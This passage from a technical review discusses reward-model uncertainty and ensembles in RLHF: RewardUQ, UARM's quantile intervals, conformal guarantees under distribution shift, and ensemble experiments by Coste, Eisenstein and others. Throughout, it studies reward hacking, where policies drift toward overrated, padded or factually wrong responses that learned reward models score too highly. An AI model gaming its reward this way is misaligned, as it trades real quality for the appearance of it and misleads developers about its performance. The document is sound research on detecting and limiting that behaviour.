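u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the other response, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how narrow the starting distribution is. Suppose z has two features, λ is 1, and the data consist of 99 comparisons in which the responses differ only in the first feature, by one unit. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. This uncertainty is essentially the weighted length in Zhu's pessimistic penalty, with a reference vector of zero.

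The full formula gives each comparison a weight that is largest when the predicted probability is near 50%. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out, as earlier work does, which reduces the computation needed to update H. Without them, H does not depend on which response the labellers preferred, so the uncertainty measures only how unfamiliar a response is and would be the same if every label were wrong.

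### Which design works best

*RewardUQ* gives each response an interval from r − b·u to r + b·u, where b is 2 for the small heads and for dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share on which it is confident and wrong. With a for accuracy, the ranking score is

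CT / (a + 0.2 · (1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2 · a)

Suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 40 of its correct predictions and 5 of its incorrect ones. Its confident predictions are right 89% of the time and its unconfident ones 73%, so its uncertainty helps identify its mistakes. Its ranking score is 0.34, but a model with the same accuracy that is confident in every prediction scores 0.40. The ranking score can therefore favour a model that gives no information about which of its predictions are wrong.

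*RewardUQ* partly guards against this when choosing settings such as the learning rate. It caps the ECE at 0.05 and a separate error for the interval bounds at 0.01. The bound error counts only cases where the actual frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide intervals always pass.

The overlap test also treats the two responses' uncertainties as unrelated. In Zhu's example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the intervals can overlap even when the comparisons are enough to establish which response is better. The test then classifies a well-supported preference as uncertain.

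The researchers tuned each design on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons based on AI feedback. They also trained on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested everything on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Some reward models started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters, which their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout designs went only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

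The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model often mattered more than the design, especially for the two designs with a frozen backbone. These two did worse than LoRA and dropout when started from a general language model, but improved greatly when started from a Skywork reward model. LoRA and dropout were less sensitive to the starting model because they also train the backbone. Most earlier studies had started from general models, so *RewardUQ* concludes that a different starting model could have improved their estimates.

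The Skywork models raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate, so it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty estimates themselves improved. Relying on these models is also risky because a head on a frozen backbone can estimate uncertainty only about its own weights, so the estimate doesn't account for any mistake the backbone learned from those 26 million comparisons.

Calibration differed little between designs. For the Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the ECE was below 0.1 and the bound error below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound error usually stayed below 0.04, but it jumped for the small heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model. The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The confident-true rate rose faster with model size than the confident-false rate fell.

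None of the test responses came from a policy optimised against these reward models. The researchers deliberately left out policy training so that the details of PPO or DPO would not obscure the quality of the estimates. Zhang and colleagues see this as a general gap in uncertainty benchmarks, which mostly measure how accurate an estimate is and seldom how much it improves the decisions based on it.

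### How closely disagreement follows error

In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) looked directly at the size of the errors. They used human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They built ensembles by fine-tuning the same pretrained model several times, each time with a new random final layer and a random half of the comparisons.

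The error in a predicted probability can't be measured from a single human label, so Gleave and Irving trained one model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They sampled labels from this oracle, trained the ensembles on some of them, and measured each error as the KL divergence between the oracle's prediction and the ensemble's. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities.

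The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Even at that peak, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. These correlations may be too high, because an oracle built from a similar language model can share the ensemble's mistakes, and the test would not count those as errors. Despite this weak detection of errors, the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on human labels, and calibration improved with larger models and more data.

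Gleave and Irving also tried using the uncertainty for active learning, which means choosing which comparisons to label next. They repeatedly drew 16 random comparisons and kept the most informative one, until they had 4,096. One rule picked the comparison with the predicted probability closest to 50%, another picked the one with the most disagreement among ensemble members, and a third followed a randomly chosen member. None significantly outperformed random choice. The first rule probably failed because people disagree about many of the comparisons near 50%, so labels for them teach the model little. That does not explain why the disagreement rule failed, because it is meant to ignore such comparisons.

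Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs little data because it stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, but this also keeps the members close to one another. The two researchers suggested pretraining several language models separately. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that shared pretraining limits an ensemble's diversity. *RewardUQ* got better results by starting from an already specialised model, which seems to conflict with this finding. But its ranking score rewards accuracy as well as good uncertainty estimates, and the paper did not measure how strongly uncertainty correlated with the size of errors.

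Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, offered another explanation for the failure of active learning. They measured disagreement as

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

If two members both predict 50%, the result is zero, because they agree that either response is equally likely to be preferred. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the result is 0.37 nats. Choosing the comparisons with the highest values again did no better than random choice on the Reddit data, even with backbones of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Melo and colleagues found that the rule kept picking near-duplicates, and only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct.

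They then added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen. The new rule needed about 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. Further tests indicated that both disagreement and the bonus contributed, so disagreement does carry some useful information. However, duplicates may not fully explain Gleave and Irving's result, because picking one comparison out of 16 random ones already limits repetition, and the weak correlation with error does not depend on how they chose comparisons.

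### Predicting a range of ratings

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one reward model to predict a range, instead of using an ensemble. Their method, UARM, needs training data in which responses have numerical ratings rather than comparisons. The model outputs several quantiles, which are values that the rating should fall below with a given probability. To learn the 90% quantile, training uses a loss of 0.9 for each point by which the output is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high. The average loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the output. The middle quantile serves as the score.

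Pan and colleagues then set the interval's width with conformal prediction, a general method for giving intervals a guaranteed hit rate. For each response in a held-out set, they count how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles are needed to cover the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of that many gaps. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90%, they take the 900th smallest count. If this is 12, the interval for every new response is its narrowest block of 12 gaps. The interval is therefore wider for responses whose quantiles lie farther apart.

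UARM uses the width to change how GRPO treats each response. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a "brief and practical tip". A concise, useful answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold type and buzzwords scores 20, and the group mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so training makes the worse answer more likely.

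UARM converts each width into a noise variance nᵢ² and subtracts the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores, which leaves a signal variance s². The new advantage is

s² / (s² + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − μ) / s

where μ is the group's ordinary mean. The first factor is close to zero for a response with a very wide interval, so the long answer loses most of its influence. But the useful answer is still below the mean of 9, and its position can get worse. Suppose the long answer has a noise standard deviation of 12 and the other three have almost none. The long answer's advantage falls to about +0.20, while the useful answer's goes from −0.15 to about −0.36, because s is smaller than the original standard deviation. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain scores would avoid this.

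The noise formula also seems to give too much noise. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, but Pan and colleagues divide the full width by only 1.645. This doubles the noise's standard deviation and quadruples its variance.

A more basic difficulty is that quantiles describe how much ratings vary among similar responses, which is mainly aleatoric uncertainty. The interval is wide for a response that raters disagree about, even if the model has seen thousands like it. It may be narrow for a response unlike anything in the training data, because nothing in training forces the quantiles apart there.

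Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three datasets of rated responses. For each method, they measured prediction errors on the half of the test set with the lowest estimated uncertainty. R² is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | R², deep ensemble | R², UARM | Mean squared error, deep ensemble | Mean squared error, UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
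| HelpSteer | 0.395 | 0.543 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.881 | 0.985 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

UARM did better than the deep ensemble on all three. The ensemble's own uncertainty also seems to have helped. On HelpSteer, the ensemble had a mean squared error of 0.433 on the half it was most certain about, compared with 0.611 for an ordinary reward model on a randomly chosen half. However, these figures don't show how much of a method's score comes from recognising its errors and how much comes from making fewer of them.

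The paper's abstract reports less reward hacking and better alignment after training. However, its experiments include only these offline prediction tests, and its limitations section lists online RLHF performance as future work. The June 2026 version therefore includes no training results to support the claim about reward hacking.

### Why calibration may not survive optimisation

None of these tests use responses selected for a high score. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that scored English summaries and translated the summaries into French, Spanish and German to see how its calibration would change. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%, and the ECE rose from 14.5% to 20.0%. Translating only the prompts had much less effect on accuracy and lowered the ECE to 10.8%.

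LeVine and colleagues then replaced, inserted or deleted random words to control the size of the shift. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, leaving the model overconfident. Confidence also dropped sharply after many changes, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. A policy that drifts gradually and stays fluent is probably closer to the case with few changes, where the model's confidence was least reliable. However, LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that random word changes are a crude substitute for optimisation.

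They also tested a way of detecting unfamiliar responses from the scores alone. It computes −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) for the two responses and treats high values as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given one translated and one original example, it identified the translated one about 73% of the time. But the value falls as the scores rise, so a penalty based on it would shrink when a policy finds an overrated response, when it should grow.

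A conformal guarantee does not solve the problem, because it requires exchangeable data, which means that swapping the new response with any held-out response would not change the probabilities. The new response is then equally likely to have any rank among 1,000 responses, so a cut-off at rank 900 covers it 90% of the time. A policy trained on the reward model's scores breaks this condition because it produces overrated responses more often than would happen by chance.

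Intervals can cover the true rating for 90% of the reference policy's responses and still miss it every time for the overrated response from the earlier example, which that policy produces once in 1,000 samples. If the policy then learns to produce only that response, coverage falls to zero. *C-GRPO* (2026), which adds conformal prediction to GRPO, proves its guarantee for a fixed policy and independent examples from one distribution. Under distribution shift, its bound lets coverage fall in proportion to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the example, this distance is 0.999 out of a maximum of 1.

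Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied the same difficulty in protein design, where engineers train a model to predict how well proteins work and then choose new proteins with high predicted scores. They restored the guarantee by weighting each data point by its probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The full method requires working out how the choice of proteins would have changed if each data point had been left out. In RLHF, that would mean retraining the reward model and the policy repeatedly.

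Ordinary weights are enough if the held-out data are not used in training, but these weights can still become extreme. In the earlier example of a 100-token response, the weight is about 13,800. If 1,000 held-out responses have an average weight of 1, the new response carries about 93% of the total weight. A 90% interval becomes infinitely wide once that share exceeds 10%, so the guarantee holds but the interval is uninformative.

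UARM also uses its calibrated widths to train the policy, so the policy depends on the held-out data. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that using conformal intervals to choose a policy invalidates the intervals' coverage guarantee, even if they would be valid for any policy fixed in advance. Picking the most heavily optimised policy that still looks safe also favours policies whose risk estimates happen to be too low.

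Another approach is to limit how far the policy moves from a safe reference policy. It caps π/π₀, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, for every response. Data from the reference policy is used to find the highest cap that keeps the expected rate of some harm, such as false medical claims, below a chosen limit. Rejection sampling then enforces the cap by discarding some of the new policy's responses. The guarantee covers the policy with the chosen cap, but it requires reliable harm labels for the reference policy's responses. The method does not identify which reward scores are wrong, and none of its three experiments optimised a policy against a learned model of human preferences.

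## Ensemble experiments with a simulated human judge

To find out whether an uncertainty penalty still works under optimisation, researchers have to train a policy against it and measure true quality during training. Coste and colleagues published the first study of this kind for ensembles of language reward models in October 2023. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

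### How the 2023 study worked

The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating RLHF. Its developers had trained the model on human preferences. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The learned reward models also came from Pythia and had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

Coste and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy and the reward models on 10,000 demonstrations. The policy then generated two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold reward model labeled the better one. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data.

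In one version of the experiment, the labels came directly from the gold reward model. In the other, the researchers flipped 25% of them at random to imitate disagreement between people, citing typical agreement rates of 60% to 75%. Two labellers who each make independent errors on 25% of comparisons agree 62.5% of the time, which is near the noisy end of that range. Agreement of 75% would require an error rate of about 15%.

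The researchers optimised the policy against the mean, worst-case and variance-penalty rules. For the baseline, they used each of the five reward models on its own and averaged the results.

### Best-of-n results

With 44-million-parameter reward models and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than the single-model average by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it, though the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. The worst-case and variance-penalty rules showed no overoptimisation with or without noise, but the mean rule overoptimised when labels were noisy.

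The experiment without label noise was a weak test of overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues write that overoptimisation was difficult to observe within their sampling budget, so they used noisy labels to highlight it.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, because reward scores have no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a gain of 75%, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be a gain of 21%. Win rates avoid this problem by counting the share of prompts on which the ensemble's response has a higher gold score than the single model's, so 50% means no improvement. With 44-million-parameter reward models and noisy labels, the very large percentage gains corresponded to win rates of 57.8% for the mean rule, 58.3% for the worst-case rule and 58.2% for the variance-penalty rule.

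The paper also gives win rates for the smallest and largest reward models, again with noisy labels:

| Reward model size | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement came from averaging the five scores, and penalising disagreement added little. In PPO, averaging barely helped the smallest reward models, and nearly all of the gain came from the penalty. One likely reason is that PPO, unlike best-of-n, changes the policy, so training can push it towards responses whose average score across the five models is still too high.

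### Reinforcement learning results

Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score. At every penalty strength, both rules did at least as well as the single-model average.

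The KL penalty and the ensemble therefore seem to serve different functions. The ensemble lowers the scores of responses on which its members disagree, which allows a much weaker KL penalty on how far the policy moves. But in their main comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL coefficient with the best final gold score. A developer without a gold reward model would need human evaluations to make that choice.

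During training under the mean rule, the variance of the ensemble members' scores rose almost threefold without label noise and about 2.5-fold with it. Under the variance-penalty rule with λ = 0.1, it rose by only about 20% with noisy labels. The policy trained on the mean had thus moved towards responses that the members disagreed about, and the penalty largely prevented this.

Most runs lasted 3,000 PPO steps. In runs extended to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best level. The gains also persisted when 35% of the labels were wrong.

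### Model size, data and random seeds

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised gold scores, and ensembles raised them further at each size tested. Even with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, nearly as large as the policy, the conservative rules beat a single model. PPO changed the policy more slowly with these large reward models, so the researchers doubled the number of steps to 6,000. The gap between ensembles and single models became clearer in the longer runs.

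Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth member made little difference in most cases. The variance-penalty rule worked well over a fairly wide range of λ. Validation loss did not predict which single reward models would fail. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did, so choosing by validation loss could have meant choosing one of the worse models.

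The main PPO comparison used three random seeds, and the other PPO experiments used one because the results varied little. The seeds changed the policy's training but not the reward models, so we don't know how much the results would vary with five newly trained reward models. That variation matters more here because the method depends on differences between reward models.

### Sharing one backbone

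An ensemble of five large reward models needs about five times the memory of one, and every response has to pass through all five. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced the memory and computation needed in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by putting three linear heads on one language model and using the lowest of their scores. They fine-tuned the shared backbone along with the heads, unlike in the frozen-backbone designs in *RewardUQ*.

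The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion, all from the OPT family of open models. The experiments used the same instruction data as the 2023 study, with 25% label noise, and results were averaged over three seeds. A policy trained on a single reward model overoptimised, and its gold score fell. The three-headed model prevented most of this decline and reached gold scores similar to those of an ensemble of three separate reward models.

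Ahmed and colleagues report large savings in memory and training time but give no measurements. The savings can be roughly estimated from the set-up. Three separate reward models have 3.9 billion parameters in total, while the shared version has little more than 1.3 billion, because each linear head adds only a few thousand. The shared version scores a response with one pass through a language model instead of three. It also needed one pass through the training data, while the separate models had three each, or nine in total.

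When the researchers trained the separate models for just one pass, the full ensemble no longer prevented overoptimisation. Shorter training alone therefore can't explain the three-headed model's success. The researchers suggest that the shared design better handles features that the comparisons leave undetermined, but they did not test this.

The experiment also does not show whether pessimism was necessary, since it did not include a policy trained on the mean of the three heads. The full ensemble might have performed better with more members. Ahmed and colleagues used three because they understood earlier work to have found no benefit from more, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from a fourth.

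### Later tests of ensembles

In *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), Sun, Shen and colleagues repeated the best-of-n comparison in many more settings. They trained small neural networks and decision-tree models on embeddings from the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma, and averaged the scores of ten models. The neural networks had fewer than 600,000 parameters, so the team could train 12,000 reward models in less than a day without graphics processors. The responses came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments covered two tasks, five dataset sizes and four levels of label error, with five runs each.

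In Sun and colleagues' experiments, averaging significantly improved the selected responses when many labels were wrong, but helped less when the error rate was about 5%. The 2023 study also found larger gains under label noise. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to conservative modelling, but they tested only the mean rule, so their results are better evidence that averaging cancels the effects of noisy labels than that pessimism prevents reward hacking. They used at most 500 responses per prompt, or about 5.2 nats, which is less optimisation pressure than the 2023 study applied.

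*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results from a larger PPO experiment. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model from Llama 3 on 57,000 comparisons and used it to label 30,000 more. They then optimised a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the baselines, which included four-member worst-case and variance-penalty ensembles, still overoptimised. According to the paper, ensemble members can all overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

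Their data support the idea that unfamiliarity is the problem. They called a response unsupported if it contained any token that a model of the reward model's training data predicted would not occur at that point. In comparisons between a response from the policy in training and one from the initial policy, the reward model's preference matched the gold model's 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. Their method, which penalises unsupported tokens, kept the gold score rising in all three settings.

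These results conflict with the 2023 study less than they seem to. Dai and colleagues treated the KL penalty as a separate baseline, and Coste and colleagues had also found that ensembles without a KL penalty still overoptimised. The newer experiment shows that the problem persists with larger models and a different gold reward model. It doesn't show whether an ensemble combined with a small KL penalty would fail at that scale. The ensembles were also baselines in a paper proposing a competing method, so their settings may not have been the best available.

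A method must let the policy keep improving as well as prevent a decline. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a worst-case rule that uses no ensemble and lets an adversary change one reward model's scores by a limited total amount. In their experiments, the policy trained with this rule peaked at a gold score of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO.

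A small example shows why. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1 and 0, and the adversary can change the scores by two points in total. The adversary lowers the score of whichever response the policy produces more often. The policy therefore gets the best worst-case average by producing each response half the time, as if the reward model had scored them equally. Wang and colleagues instead minimise worst-case regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same altered scores. In the example, the policy then produces the higher-scoring response 75% of the time. Their method reached a peak gold score of 1.43 without a KL penalty in the training objective. The worst-case rule for ensembles is less extreme because it lowers a response's score only as far as one of the trained reward models does, but the same objection applies when one member gives low scores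 to good responses.

Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would still help if developers kept collecting comparisons during training. Wolf and colleagues partly answered this by combining the reward models from successive rounds of their iterated experiment. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and eight seeds. Averaging the reward models gave no significant gain over using the latest one, perhaps because the earlier models had not been trained on responses from the newest policy and their scores may have added little useful information.

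Increasing the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters, however, improved the mean and worst-case rules more than the other methods. By the fourth round, these rules nearly matched a single reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Because the ensemble members came from different rounds, this experiment does not test whether five models trained on all of the latest data would do better than one.

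### What a simulated judge can and cannot measure

A gold reward model can score the policy at every stage of training, using only the compute needed to run it. The 2023 best-of-n test involved scoring 12.5 million responses, far more than people could have judged. The same model also judges every method, so researchers can find where quality peaks and compare methods without variation between labellers.

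The gold reward model is itself a neural network that approximates human preferences. In one example from the 2023 paper, the policies were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained by PPO on a single reward model wrote a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The variance-penalty policy wrote a less repetitive answer but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues describe the conservative methods' answers as strong, and they do read better, but a high gold score does not guarantee that an answer is factually correct.

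This problem is worse when the gold reward model and the learned reward models share features. If they all overrate confident or padded answers, padding raises measured quality and overoptimisation stays hidden. The risk is greatest in the shared-backbone experiment, where the judge and the reward models came from the same family. A judge from another family reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that errors can transfer between judges from different families.

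Random errors in the judge have the opposite effect and make an ensemble look worse than it is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of K reward models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the mean score's error = σ² · (1/K + ρ · (K − 1)/K)

With five members and σ² = 1, the variance of the ensemble mean is 0.2 if the members' errors are independent and 0.6 if their correlation ρ is 0.5. In the second case, averaging five members reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones would. Adding members never brings the variance below ρσ².

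Suppose the five ensemble members' errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, but the gold score contains random noise with a variance of 0.5. Researchers measure each member's error by subtracting the gold score, so the same noise enters all five measurements. The measured variance of the mean's error rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and the errors appear to have a correlation of one third, while the members' disagreement doesn't change. A simulated experiment with one judge therefore cannot separate mistakes shared by the ensemble from noise in the judge.

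Afrin and Shihab prove that two judges would solve this problem if their errors were independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, because the noise would then cancel on average. When they compared two real judges from different model families, the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The choice of gold reward model could therefore change which method appears to work on open-ended tasks, the main use of RLHF.

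Label noise in these experiments also differs from human error. When 25% of labels are flipped at random, the response that the gold reward model prefers still has a 75% chance of winning each comparison, so more data will reveal the right order. People make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, a pattern that Sun and colleagues included in their simulation. They can also make the same mistake consistently, in which case every ensemble member learns it. Averaging handles random errors best, so the large gains with noisy labels may overstate how much ensembles help with human data. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judges are more consistent than people.

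On tasks with checkable answers, reward models can be tested without a learned judge. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, then used up to five reward models to pick one answer per problem. A pick counted as correct if it exactly matched the known solution. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), averaged over all possible choices of reward models.

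No rule did significantly better than the plain mean. The mean of all five reward models picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the worst-case and uncertainty-penalty rules did so for 13. A perfect selector would have done so for 44. Only about 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules. It also involved no policy training. The results still suggest that most of the gap to a perfect selector came from errors that combining these reward models could not remove.

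## Ensemble experiments with human preference data

In a simulated experiment, the gold reward model defines what counts as a good response. Researchers who use human comparisons have no such reference, so they have to evaluate the policy with other reward models, a language model judge or, at much greater cost, people.

### The split-data test

In an early version of this check, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained policies against reward models fitted to one half of their comparisons, then scored the policies with reward models fitted to the other half. Their models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained policies of all seven sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size.

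The two halves' scores eventually diverged in every run, but larger reward models were harder to exploit. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored lower with the 52-billion-parameter reward model than policies of the same size trained against a large one.

Reward models from the two halves can share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues later pointed out that one reason is their shared pretraining data, which limits how different the models can be. The test also capped responses at 32 tokens, so a policy had little room to raise its score with longer responses.

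For a later policy, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots from different stages of training. The reward model predicted considerably larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of the discrepancy arose because the policy was trained by adding one reply to a conversation that other models had written, while the crowdworkers talked with the snapshots from beginning to end. On the crowdworkers' own conversations, the reward model's predictions came much closer to their choices.

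### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that shared pretraining hides errors, and designed their study, released in 2023 and published in 2024, to test this. They pretrained T5, a family of language models, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

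The reward models could form two kinds of five-member ensemble. A pretraining ensemble takes one reward model from each pretraining run. A fine-tuning ensemble, the kind used in the 2023 study by Coste and colleagues, takes all five from a single run, so its members differ only in the last stage of training.

Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, used human comparisons. The dialogue data came from Bai's team. The third task, writing factually accurate summaries of news articles, used no preference data. Its reward models learned from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

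The researchers optimised policies with best-of-n, using up to 64 responses for Reddit and 32 for dialogue, and with PPO at several strengths of KL penalty. They assessed the results with two automatic judges, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons and PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those comparisons and was only prompted to pick the better response. PaLM 2 judged each pair eight times in each order, and the majority decided. Because of the cost, the researchers used it only for the 3-billion-parameter reward models. No people rated the final policies.

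### Equal accuracy, different scores

A training procedure is underspecified when it produces models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. The reward models closely fit this description. At the largest size, nearly all of them were right on about 71% of held-out Reddit comparisons.

The reward models' scores differed much more on optimised responses. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its picks an average of 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored those picks 1.96 points higher, and reward models from different runs scored them 1.68 points higher.

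If the reward models from different pretraining runs give the better estimate, the first reward model overestimated the gain by 0.53 points. Checking it against models from its own pretraining run would have revealed only 0.25 points of that, just under half. At the two smaller sizes, the same check would have revealed less than a third. The true overestimate may be larger, because all 25 reward models learned from the same comparisons.

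Reward models also picked the same summary more often when they shared a pretraining run. Two of the largest models picked the same summary out of 64 on 43% of prompts if they came from the same run, and on 26% if they came from different runs. For the smallest models, these figures were 59% and 30%. Fine-tuning seeds therefore produced more variety in the largest models than in the smallest, though still less than pretraining seeds did.

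A reward model's ranking of unusual summaries thus depended heavily on what it had learned in pretraining. The pretraining ensemble has an advantage because its members do not all share the chance effects of a single pretraining run.

### Best-of-n results

The table gives win rates, the share of prompts on which the T5 judge preferred the selected response to an ordinary one from the reference policy. Both ensembles use the mean rule. The Reddit figures are for 64 responses per prompt and the dialogue figures are for 32.

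| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

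The order is the same in every row. On Reddit posts at the largest size, an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised the win rate by 2.0 points, and one whose members also differed in pretraining seed raised it by 4.7. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model did as well on Reddit as a pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total), but the ensemble was slightly better on dialogue.

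Ensembles also beat single reward models on both tasks in PaLM 2's evaluation. In that evaluation, pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles on Reddit posts, but the two did not differ significantly on dialogue.

Penalising disagreement made little difference. For the largest pretraining ensemble on Reddit, the mean rule won 90.0% of the time, subtracting one standard deviation won 89.5%, and the worst-case rule won 88.3%. The two conservative rules did slightly better only for the smallest reward models on Reddit. At this level of optimisation, ensembles helped mainly by averaging out individual errors. Sampling 64 responses gives about 3.2 nats of KL divergence, far less than the 8.4 nats that Coste and colleagues reached.

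### Reinforcement learning results

PPO moved the policies much further, and overoptimisation appeared. The next table shows the T5 judge's score on the dialogue task before and after halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. A fall means that the weaker KL penalty made the responses worse by the judge's measure.

| Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
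|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.03 → −0.35 | 1.50 → 0.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |
| 770 million | 1.83 → 1.51 | 2.09 → 2.20 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 2.02 → 2.32 | 2.15 → 2.48 | 2.20 → 2.55 |

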